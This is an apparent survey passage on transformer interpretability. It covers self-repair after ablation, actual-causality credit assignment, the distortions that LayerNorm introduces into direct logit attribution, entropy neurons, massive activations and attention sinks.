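McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may produce a "natural dropout". If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component, a network that can cope without it will perform better while the component is being repaired. They present this as conjecture and mention superposition as another possible cause.

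The work on Pythia suggests a different explanation, that repair is a side effect. Gupta and colleagues read the stream with the logit lens and found that in the four smaller models, the correct name's lead rose above its final value and then fell. Later suppression might exist to correct this overshoot. Removing the copying heads would then leave less to correct, and the weaker suppression would offset part of the loss even without a mechanism for coping with damage. In the 6.9B and 12B models, the lead was greatest at the output, which fits their weaker suppression. During training, the strength of suppression broadly followed the size of the overshoot, but the researchers did not manipulate either. The explanation also covers only the drop in suppression, not why a later attention layer would contribute more.

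Training clearly plays a part in this. Patrawala and colleagues, who found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in ordinary runs, examined saved versions of OLMo 7B from different points in pretraining. The cancellation was absent after 5% of training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. It had appeared by 21% and grew stronger until the end, even though weight decay penalises large weights.

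The response also seems to depend on what was removed, rather than being a general reaction to a disturbed stream. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablating blocks in a vision model with meaningless disturbances of the same size, and found that compensation depended on what the block had computed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found something similar in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers revealed the known backup heads, but removing other sets of three heads did not, even though it caused about as much damage.

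### Which component deserves the credit

It is unclear whether a layer is responsible for the answer it supplied if a later layer would have supplied it anyway. McGrath and colleagues raise this question and suggest addressing it with actual causality, the study of what caused a particular event.

In the standard example of preemption, two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. Her throw caused the bottle to break, even though it would have broken without her. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) treats the Hydra effect and the backup heads as the same pattern. In such cases, a test that checks only whether the outcome changes without a component would wrongly conclude that the component didn't cause it.

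*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) sets out the current version of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause. The definition lets an experimenter first hold some other variables at their actual values, then change the candidate cause. In the actual case, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With that held fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause. In a transformer, this means ablating a component while its backups keep their outputs from the intact run. Holding every later component fixed gives the direct effect.

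In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the name task in GPT-2 small. When they patched each group of heads and let everything else respond, the backup heads had an effect of 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. They then held varying sets of later components at their normal values and averaged the results, since researchers rarely know in advance which components to hold. The average effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups, which agrees better with what the heads write in the intact model.

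Erasure is a harder case for this rule. Suppose a head contributes 3 to a score, an eraser contributes −3, and everything else contributes 1. Removing the head leaves the score at 1, because the eraser then contributes 0. But if the eraser is held at −3, removing the head lowers the score to −2 and reverses the answer. The head would then count as a cause of the right answer, even though the eraser had cancelled all of its output.

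Researchers can also be wrong when they infer an overall effect from a chain of local ones. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. His survival depended on ducking, and he ducked because of the boulder, but he would also have survived without the boulder. In the same way, the score depends on the eraser and the eraser depends on the head, but the score doesn't depend on the head.

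Backups pose the opposite problem, because an intact model may give no sign of them. Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect as a component that does nothing. Their method ablates each candidate $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen set $S$ already removed, and measures how much the effect grows:

$$\text{growth}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

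Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output distribution. With the name movers as $S$, this score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The researchers then removed the name movers and held the eight top-scoring heads at their original outputs. This reduced performance by a further 0.90 logits, so these heads were responsible for much of the repair. However, the method requires a starting set $S$ and finds only the backups for that set.

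Preemption at least leaves one component that stands out in the intact run. If both rocks had hit the bottle together, removing just one throw would have changed nothing, and neither child would have stood out. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) found similar redundancy in small transformers trained to reverse or sort sequences. Ablating a group of seemingly unimportant components together did 14 times as much damage as expected from ablating each one separately. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown such simultaneous causes in large language models, where contributions to the same result usually add up and each has some measurable effect.

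One way to share the credit is a score called responsibility, which *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) defines as

$$\text{Resp} = \frac{1}{1 + |\Gamma|}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the smallest set of other parts that one must change before the candidate makes a difference. Two components that could each produce the answer alone would get ½ each, and ten would get a tenth each. The basic definition assumes an outcome that either happens or doesn't. To use it on a language model, researchers would need to choose such an outcome, for example whether the top token changes, and then search through sets of components for the smallest one that works.

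## How the final normalisation hides the loss of a head

McGrath and colleagues traced the compensation in Chinchilla to later layers. But a logit can also recover when no later component changes its output, because the final normalisation divides the stream by its scale, and an ablation usually makes that scale smaller. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed single attention heads from several models running on ordinary text and found this effect.

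### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda worked mainly with Pythia models and The Pile, the text collection behind Pythia's training, and also tested GPT-2 and Llama 7B. At each token they recorded a head's direct effect on the logit of the word that really came next. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the logit again. Self-repair is the part of the change that the head's own term doesn't explain:

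$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

DE is the head's direct effect at the original normalisation scale, so it equals the head's DLA. The replacement output comes from unrelated text and rarely raises the right word's logit, so the change in DE is usually close to minus the original DE. If replacing the output of a head that contributes 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit falls by 0.7 instead, self-repair is −0.2. Rushing and Nanda regard negative values for helpful heads as damage to later components rather than repair, and don't study them.

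The researchers ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn over a million tokens. For many heads, the logit fell on average, but by less than the head's direct effect. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so to compare models the researchers kept the 2% of tokens on which each head contributed most. In every model family, many heads in the later layers showed repair.

Results for individual tokens varied far more than these averages suggest. In plots of four heads from Pythia-410M, removing the same head could lower the logit by almost the head's full direct effect on one token and by much less on another. On some tokens the repair was larger than the original direct effect, so the model predicted the right word more strongly without the head. For two of the four heads, the direct effect did not clearly predict how far the logit would move. McGrath and colleagues had seen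 a similarly weak correlation for whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that removing a whole layer was too drastic, but single heads turned out to be no more predictable.

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed repair. Neither attention nor an MLP can explain this, because Pythia runs the two in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after the last heads.

### How a smaller scale raises the logit

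Write $r$ for the final stream, $S$ for its normalisation scale and $u$ for the right token's unembedding vector with the learned gain folded in. The logit is $u \cdot r / S$. Suppose an ablation changes the output of a last-layer head by $\Delta h$ and the scale to $S'$. The new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{u \cdot (r + \Delta h)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}\right)$$

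since $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} = u \cdot \Delta h / S$. Subtracting the old logit gives the formula in the paper:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

The first term is the change in the original logit, including the head's contribution, due to rescaling. It is positive if the scale shrinks and the logit is positive. The second term is the loss of the head's contribution, slightly enlarged by the new scale. Because the logit is usually much larger than any one head's contribution, even a small change in scale can offset much of the loss.

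For example, take a logit of 15 and a head whose removal takes away 0.5 at the old scale:

| $S/S'$ | New logit | Change | Share of the loss hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 14.21 | −0.79 | −58% |
| 1.00 | 14.50 | −0.50 | 0% |
| 1.02 | 14.79 | −0.21 | 58% |
| 1.04 | 15.08 | +0.08 | 116% |

With a ratio of 1.02, the normalisation hides almost 60% of the loss even though no component has responded. With a ratio of 1.04, it more than offsets the loss, so the head appears to have been harmful. Rushing and Nanda saw this in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where replacing a helpful head's output with zeros could raise the right token's logit.

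The first term also depends on where zero lies on the logit scale, so the researchers shift the logits at each position to make their average zero.

This kind of repair does little to help the right token beat a close rival, because the new scale multiplies every logit by the same factor. Suppose the runner-up in the example has a logit of 12 that doesn't depend on the head. With a ratio of 1.02, it rises to 12.24. The right token's lead falls from 3 to 2.55, when at the old scale it would have fallen to 2.50. The normalisation has hidden 58% of the loss in the logit but only 10% of the loss in the lead. This is why the normalisation explained so little of the repair in the name task, where a 4% change in scale acted on a remaining logit difference of just 0.57.

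### Why the scale usually shrinks

Ignoring the subtraction of the mean in LayerNorm, the scale is proportional to the length of the stream. If $h$ is the head's output and $o$ the sum of everything else, then

$$\lVert o + h \rVert^2 = \lVert o \rVert^2 + 2\, o \cdot h + \lVert h \rVert^2$$

Zero ablation leaves only the first term, so the stream gets shorter unless the rest of it points against the head strongly enough to outweigh $\lVert h \rVert^2$. Resample ablation substitutes another vector, often of similar length, so the stream gets shorter mainly when the original output was better aligned with the rest of the stream than the replacement is. Rushing and Nanda think this is likely on tokens where a head has a large direct effect, because other components are probably promoting the same word. Mean ablation should fall between the two, since averaging partly cancels outputs that differ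 between texts and leaves a shorter vector.

The measurements follow this order. For head 2 in layer 11 of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most, $S$ was larger than $S'$ in 100% of cases with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resample ablation. The researchers chose this head because it shows the effect clearly. In another last-layer head of the same model, zero ablation shortened the stream by about 5%. But zero ablation isn't always the most disruptive. For one head in GPT-2 small, all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts.

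### How much repair the scale explains

To separate the sources of repair, the researchers summed the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs, and attributed the rest of the repair to the final normalisation. In many layers across the models, this remainder averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect.

The paper presents the figure as a sign that the effect exists rather than a precise estimate. When a head's direct effect on a token is tiny, dividing by it gives an enormous percentage, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. The paper therefore keeps only the tokens with the largest direct effects and caps each token's percentage between 0 and 100. Because of the cap, the figure could also mean that the normalisation repaired more than the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens and nothing on the others.

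The paper sometimes describes this figure, 30% of the direct effect, as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair made up for 60% of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect would be half of the self-repair.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model, and they give normalisation a much smaller role. They checked one strongly responding neuron in each of three models. The change in scale explained at most 0.6% of a neuron's response when the ablated activations stayed within their natural range, and at most 4.5% under stronger interventions. Some of these neurons also switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it, which a change in scale can't cause because dividing by a positive number doesn't reverse a sign.

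The two estimates are compatible because they measure different things. Rushing and Nanda's ratio multiplies the whole logit, while Ahmad and colleagues ask how much it changes one neuron's far smaller contribution. The interventions also differ, because deleting an activation usually shortens the stream, but replacing it with its value on the opposite statement may not. Ahmad and colleagues still call for a control that keeps the scale fixed in deletion experiments.

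Rushing and Nanda likewise suggest freezing the normalisation during ablations, or at least avoiding zero ablation. They worry less about studies that only list which components belong to a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they would stay on the list even if ablation understated their effects. Components near the cut-off could still be misclassified, especially if the model repairs the loss of some heads much more than others.

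### Neurons that oppose the answer less

Changes in the MLPs account for another part of the repair. McGrath and colleagues had found that late MLPs stop lowering the top token's logit after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the last MLP, kept the 2% of tokens on which that MLP repaired the most, and identified the neuron that repaired the most on each token. That neuron had usually lowered the correct token's logit in the normal run and lowered it less after the ablation, which they call anti-erasure.

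The MLP as a whole usually raised the right token's logit, often by a lot, so its combined DLA would not show that some of its neurons lowered that logit.

A single neuron can do a large share of the repair. When the researchers ablated head 8 in layer 30 of Llama 7B, the top neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens they examined. But the top neurons change from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. The researchers suspect a connection with suppression neurons, which other studies had found to lower the scores of groups of related words.

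Selecting the neurons with the largest changes afterwards exaggerates the role of these neurons. Thousands of others also change, in both directions, so the top few can add up to more than the layer's whole repair. In the four models tested, about 60% of the neurons in the last MLP hardly changed. The other 40% made mostly small changes that largely cancelled out but were considerable in total. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 neurons that contributed most to the repair, out of 4,096, accounted for only about half of all the change. In Llama 7B, only the top neuron opposed the right token on average in the normal run. A few erasing neurons therefore explain part of what the MLPs do, and the rest is spread across many more neurons.

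### Repair as a side effect of refinement

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models learn to repair themselves. The normalisation effect made them doubt this, because it follows from the arithmetic of rescaling and would occur even if no part of the model had adapted to damage. They suggest that a more general tendency of transformers could also produce the other kinds of repair.

Under the iterative inference hypothesis, the stream holds a draft of the final answer, and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. Several heads at different depths can then do the same job. An earlier component writes a signal that the job is needed, and the first capable head does it and probably also writes a signal that it is done. If an experimenter ablates this head, the signal that the job is needed stays in the stream, and a later head reads it and does the job instead.

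*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, traces the hypothesis to work from 2017 and 2018 and cites self-repair as support. But Rushing and Nanda use the hypothesis to explain self-repair, so self-repair can't also be independent evidence for it.

Other evidence comes from the name task in GPT-2 small, whose backup heads sometimes copy names in more varied text even when the model is intact. When researchers gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, they started copying names in that case too. This fits the idea that the same information in the stream triggers copying in both groups. However, the transfer also removed everything that the layers in between had written, so it doesn't isolate a signal that the name has already been copied.

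The researchers also added a head's own output to the stream it reads. Some heads then contributed less, as if less were needed. For head 1 in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium, the reduction grew in proportion to the amount added. But other heads contributed more, and some contributed less on some tokens and more on others.

The loss of previous-token heads or induction heads doesn't seem to be repaired, though Rushing and Nanda report this only informally. The S-inhibition heads are another difficulty, because they are an intermediate step in a longer circuit and don't refine a provisional answer. Some tasks may be too basic or too complicated for several heads to share.

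The cancellation between neighbouring layers also complicates the hypothesis. If every layer brought the stream closer to the answer, the next layer should seldom reverse part of that change. The hypothesis can still hold if, as Patrawala and colleagues suggest, a layer removes candidate features that don't fit the context. In Llama 3.1 8B, cancellation was most frequent at tokens such as numbers, dates and line breaks, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text. It also increased through a document, by about one cancelling pair of layers per token for every 1,000 tokens of context. One would expect both patterns if later layers use context to correct an early prediction.

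### GPT-2 without normalisation

A more direct approach is to remove the changing scale from the model. Stefan Heimersheim did this for GPT-2 small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), using 500 million tokens of training text. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Luca Baroni, Heimersheim and colleagues extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

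They made each LayerNorm linear by replacing its scale with a constant equal to the scale's recent average. Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one at a time while fine-tuning continuously, first before the MLPs, then on the queries and keys, then on the values, and last before the unembedding. An extra training penalty kept the stream's scale similar across positions. The procedure needed 0.3–1% as much text as the original training.

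As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy of each model for equally long and left its LayerNorm in place. The losses on filtered text from The Pile were:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

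Some of the increase comes from the fine-tuning itself. Compared with the controls, removing LayerNorm added about 0.06 in the two smaller models and 0.01–0.02 in the two larger ones. Longer training didn't eliminate the difference.

The filter excluded texts with tokens that never appeared in the fine-tuning data, such as certain control characters. Without the filter, the average loss of the altered GPT-2 XL jumped to 130, although its median loss was close to the original model's. Three texts out of 10,000 caused the jump, with losses of up to 5 million on single tokens. The altered models were also overconfident, partly because the neurons that adjust confidence through the scale could no longer do so. The first version of the paper concluded that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. The later version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*,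 claims only that these models can perform comparably without it.

The altered models let Baroni and colleagues check DLA against a direct effect that includes the change in scale. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, left all other outputs alone and recomputed the normalisation. If $S'$ is the scale without the head, the formula above gives the difference between the two measures:

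$$\text{DLA} - \text{true direct effect} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(\text{logit} - \text{DLA})$$

In the example with a logit of 15 and a ratio of 1.02, DLA estimates the head's direct effect as 0.5, but the true value is 0.21. Across all heads of the original GPT-2 small, on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect. It was 58% in the control and zero in the model without LayerNorm. These figures are for removing a head's output completely, which tends to change the scale more than resampling does. They are also for the logit of one token, and the error would usually be smaller for the difference between that logit and a close rival's.

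Attribution patching did not improve. This method estimates the result of activation patching from a derivative, so that researchers can test many components without a separate run for each:

$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a f \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Here $f$ is the score of interest, and the derivative comes from the corrupted run. The estimate fails when $f$ curves between the two activations. Baroni and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on 480 prompts from the name task, using the stream before each layer. The errors were about the same with and without LayerNorm, so the main cause must be the other nonlinear steps, in attention and the MLPs. Many researchers had blamed normalisation because the derivative vanishes for a change that only lengthens the stream. Baroni and colleagues add in their summary that exact attribution to the logits doesn't solve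 the remaining problems. Later heads and neurons can still respond to an ablation in a model without normalisation.

The altered models are also imperfect substitutes for the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, the stream at the first token normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but in the altered version it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55% to 45%.

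Two studies extend the approach. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced all 25 normalisations in a model that is the size of GPT-2 small but uses a different attention function. This raised the loss by only 0.0087, though the result comes from a single run with additional fine-tuning. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) also tested GPT-2 models that keep only the final normalisation, which holds the scale of the output steady. Their losses were similar to those of Baroni and colleagues' models. But the final normalisation is what makes DLA inexact, so these models would still hide part of the effect of removing a head.

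## Components that matter without favouring any token

The final normalisation also lets a component change a prediction without adding to any token's logit. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied a few neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small that score low on direct logit attribution because their output vectors barely favour any token over another. No later layer can use these vectors either. But the vectors are unusually long, and weight decay would probably have shrunk them during training if they did nothing.

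### Neurons that lower the model's confidence

Suppose a neuron adds a vector $w$ at right angles to every token's unembedding vector, with the gain folded in. It contributes nothing to any logit directly, so with RMSNorm only the change of scale remains:

$$\text{logit}'_t = \frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma(x + w)}\,\text{logit}_t$$

If $w$ makes the stream vector longer, the gaps between the logits shrink and the softmax spreads the probability more evenly, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

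For example, three tokens with logits of 6, 4 and 3 have probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. If a neuron adds a vector at right angles to the stream and three quarters as long, the normalisation scale rises by 25%. This reduces the logits to 4.8, 3.2 and 2.4, and the top token's probability to 77%. The neuron's DLA is zero for all three tokens and for every logit difference. Researchers call such neurons entropy neurons, because entropy measures how evenly probability is spread.

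GPT-2 small has 50,257 unembedding vectors in a space of 768 dimensions, yet about a dozen directions in that space hardly affect the logits. Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to measure how strongly the unembedding responds to each of 768 perpendicular directions, and found that the response drops to nearly zero at about the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost entirely in the dozen or so directions that hardly affect the logits.

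To test whether the neurons work through the scale, the researchers ablated them one at a time on 25,600 tokens of web text:

1. Replace the neuron's activation with its average, recompute the final normalisation, and record how much the loss changes. This is the total effect.
2. Make the same replacement but keep the normalisation scale from the original run. This is the direct effect.

No other component comes after these neurons, so any difference between their total and direct effects must come from the scale. The two effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but the total effect was much larger for the six entropy neurons. For some of those six, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The scale accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout may be one reason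 for the variation. Of two otherwise identical versions of Pythia 160M, the one trained with dropout had an unembedding that responded more weakly to its least-used directions.

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small, 11.2378 (layer 11, neuron 2378), slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active on repeated text, where induction heads make the model confident. When Stolfo and colleagues kept the neuron's activation from rising above its usual level on a repeated passage, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. Forcing induction head 5.1 to attend only to the first token lowered the neuron's activation substantially, and doing the same to heads 5.5 and 6.9 lowered it further. These heads therefore raise the logit of the repeated token and, through this neuron, limit the model's confidence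 in it.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons also suppress copying from the prompt. Each prompt states a falsehood, then repeats it without the last word, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". In Phi-1.5, they replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with averages. Among answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5% switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% when they ablated random neurons. Among answers from the model's own knowledge, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. The effect is small, and rescaling is unlikely to explain it, because dividing all logits by the same number doesn't change which one is highest. The neurons' weak direct contributions probably decide these close cases. Tighidet and colleagues also found that the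 entropy neurons of Llama 3 8B have shorter output vectors than its other neurons, so length is not a reliable way to find them.

Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found mostly the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar weights. That comparison doesn't rule out differences in how strongly the neurons activate.

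Stolfo and colleagues found a second group of neurons that regulates confidence without using the scale. These token frequency neurons raise or lower each logit in proportion to the log of its token's frequency. One such neuron in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. The model otherwise predicts common tokens too often, so this brings its output closer to the actual token frequencies. DLA shows these changes, but they cancel out in the logit difference between two equally common tokens.

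### A few enormous values at the first token

Massive activations are extreme values that early layers write and late layers cancel. They also matter, although they are nearly the same in every text. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found them in only a few coordinates at a few positions. In one middle layer of Llama 2 7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 values were this extreme, all in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared suddenly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

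Sun and colleagues changed these values once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B perplexity | Accuracy | Llama 2 13B perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
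| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm. The model therefore needs the massive activations, much as it needs a constant bias, but not their small variations between texts. Someone who used only mean ablation would conclude that the massive activations don't matter. Direct logit attribution (DLA) would miss them too, because layers write them at earlier positions.

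Massive activations affect later positions through attention. A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Massive activations help produce this pattern because normalisation divides a vector by its length. A few huge coordinates dominate that length, so the division makes all the others tiny. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that different tokens with massive activations become nearly identical vectors after normalisation. Their keys are then nearly constant, and a head can learn queries that match them in any text. The head also copies almost the same information from these tokens each time, which acts as another constant bias.

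The same paper traces the large values to an MLP in one of the early layers. When a gated neuron's two input weight vectors point in nearly the same direction, its activation grows roughly with the square of the input's component along that direction, and large output weights amplify it further. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. That map turns almost any token towards the amplified direction. In all seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

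In a trained model, the massive activations seem to come before the sink. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that they appear two layers earlier in GPT-2, one layer earlier in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. But a model can have one without much of the other. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter model:

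| Variant | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Attention with a gate that depends on the input | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Loss computed only from position 1,024 onwards | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

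The gate can reduce a head's output directly, so the head no longer needs a harmless token to attend to. Sun and colleagues had found something similar when they gave each head of a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value. The model performed as well as before and developed no massive activations.

### Why the values become so large

It is unclear why training would produce values in the thousands if layers read only normalised vectors. Once a few coordinates dominate, making them larger hardly changes what the next layer reads, but setting them to zero completely changes the direction of the normalised vector.

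Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the answer in training. When many later tokens attend to the first one, their error signals all flow back to it. At the input to attention, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. Normalisation limits how much of this reaches the stream:

$$\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert \le \frac{\max_i |G_i|}{\sigma(x)}\, \lVert \nabla_{\tilde{x}} \mathcal{L} \rVert$$

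Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $\tilde{x}$ is the normalised stream and $G_i$ is the gain on coordinate $i$. This bound shrinks as the stream vector gets longer, so a massive activation reduces the gradient at the position where the activation is largest.

To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model, leaving the forward pass unchanged but weakening the gradients that flow back through the value vectors, mainly at sink tokens. The massive activations became much smaller, while the attention sinks largely remained. This is good evidence that the gradients help cause the massive activations, at least in small models. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gated attention in Pythia-410M reduced the sinks, the concentrated gradients and the massive activations together.

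Weight decay also affects the size of massive activations. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) continued training a model from near the point where its activations peaked, with and without weight decay. The typical size of the activations kept rising without decay and fell with it. Peak massive activations were roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength. They also found that the gradient at the sink token depends on the length of the whole vector. In their 51-million-parameter model, removing the largest coordinate changed the token's root mean square by only about 5%.

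The gradient account is probably incomplete. If sinks alone drove the growth, the model trained only on later positions should have had smaller activations than the standard one, because it had fewer sinks, but its activations were ten times as large. McClendon and colleagues also cite another explanation for the sinks themselves, a 2025 proposal by Barbero and colleagues that attending to the first token keeps a deep model from mixing its tokens' representations too much.

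*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) compares attention sinks with large coordinates in the stream. Sinks increase the denominator of the softmax, and large coordinates increase that of RMSNorm, so both scale down everything else, as entropy neurons do at the output. The paper reports that removing the normalisation eliminates these outliers but harms performance or stability. The bounded function in the table above caused no such loss, so the harm may depend on what replaces the normalisation.

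### Size and importance

Even at ordinary positions, the length of a vector is a poor measure of its importance. In GPT-2 XL, the stream's norm grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the model, or nearly fivefold over 36 layers. If a component writes a vector 5% as long as the stream, that vector is only about 1% as long as the stream after this growth, even if nothing erases it. The stream probably grows because the normalisation hides the scale of old information, which makes cancelling it harder than writing new information at a slightly larger size. The attention heads' OV matrices grow at about the same rate as the attention output, so much of the growth seems to be built into the weights.

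An early vector can still matter after this dilution, because a later component can read it with larger input weights or write a larger copy of it. Without such a copy, the vector's direct effect on the logits shrinks, and DLA reflects this.

A vector's DLA depends on its direction as well as its length, so a short vector that points towards a token's unembedding vector can have a higher DLA for that token than a much longer vector at right angles to the unembedding. Length also doesn't show what later components do with a vector. In gelu-4l, six later heads mostly erased one vector, while in Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the small J-space part of the stream often changed the model's answer.

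### Why particular coordinates stand out

Massive activations occupy single coordinates, although the architecture treats all directions in the stream alike once the normalisation gains are folded into the weights. A large feature in a random direction would be spread over hundreds of coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated the same puzzle for a related kind of outlier. In a 200-million-parameter model with a width of 1,280, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value. (Sun and colleagues distinguish such outlier features, which are large at many tokens, from massive activations, and found no overlap between the two sets of coordinates in Llama 2 7B and 13B.)

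As a general test, they measured kurtosis, which shows how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x_i - \mu)^4]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[(x_i - \mu)^2]\right)^2}$$

Here $x_i$ are the coordinates of one stream vector and $\mu$ is their mean. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should follow a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured values were far higher, and fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation to the vectors. They then tested possible causes:

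- **LayerNorm.** It treats coordinates separately, so they trained a model with a version that doesn't. The extreme values remained and were, if anything, more pronounced.
- **Rounding in the forward pass.** They rotated all the weights of that trained model. The loss, about 3.02, hardly changed, so the model doesn't depend on its original coordinates to run.
- **Rounding during training.** They trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and every layer. It performed as well as before, and the stream's kurtosis was about 3. But the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the layers themselves used. When every read and write had its own rotation, they nearly disappeared there too.

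The special coordinates therefore arise when all layers learn in the same coordinate system, and the model doesn't need them to perform well. The main remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights during training. Adam divides the gradient for each weight by a running measure of that weight's past gradients. On the first step, this makes every weight with a nonzero gradient move by about the same amount. A gradient of (5, 0) gives a step in the direction (1, 0). In rotated coordinates, the same gradient might be (3, 4). Plain gradient descent would then move along (3, 4), which is the same direction as before, but Adam moves along (1, 1), which is a different direction.

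A rotation-invariant architecture doesn't guarantee rotation-invariant weights, because the optimiser can be more likely to reach some rotated copies of a model than others, even though they all compute the same outputs.

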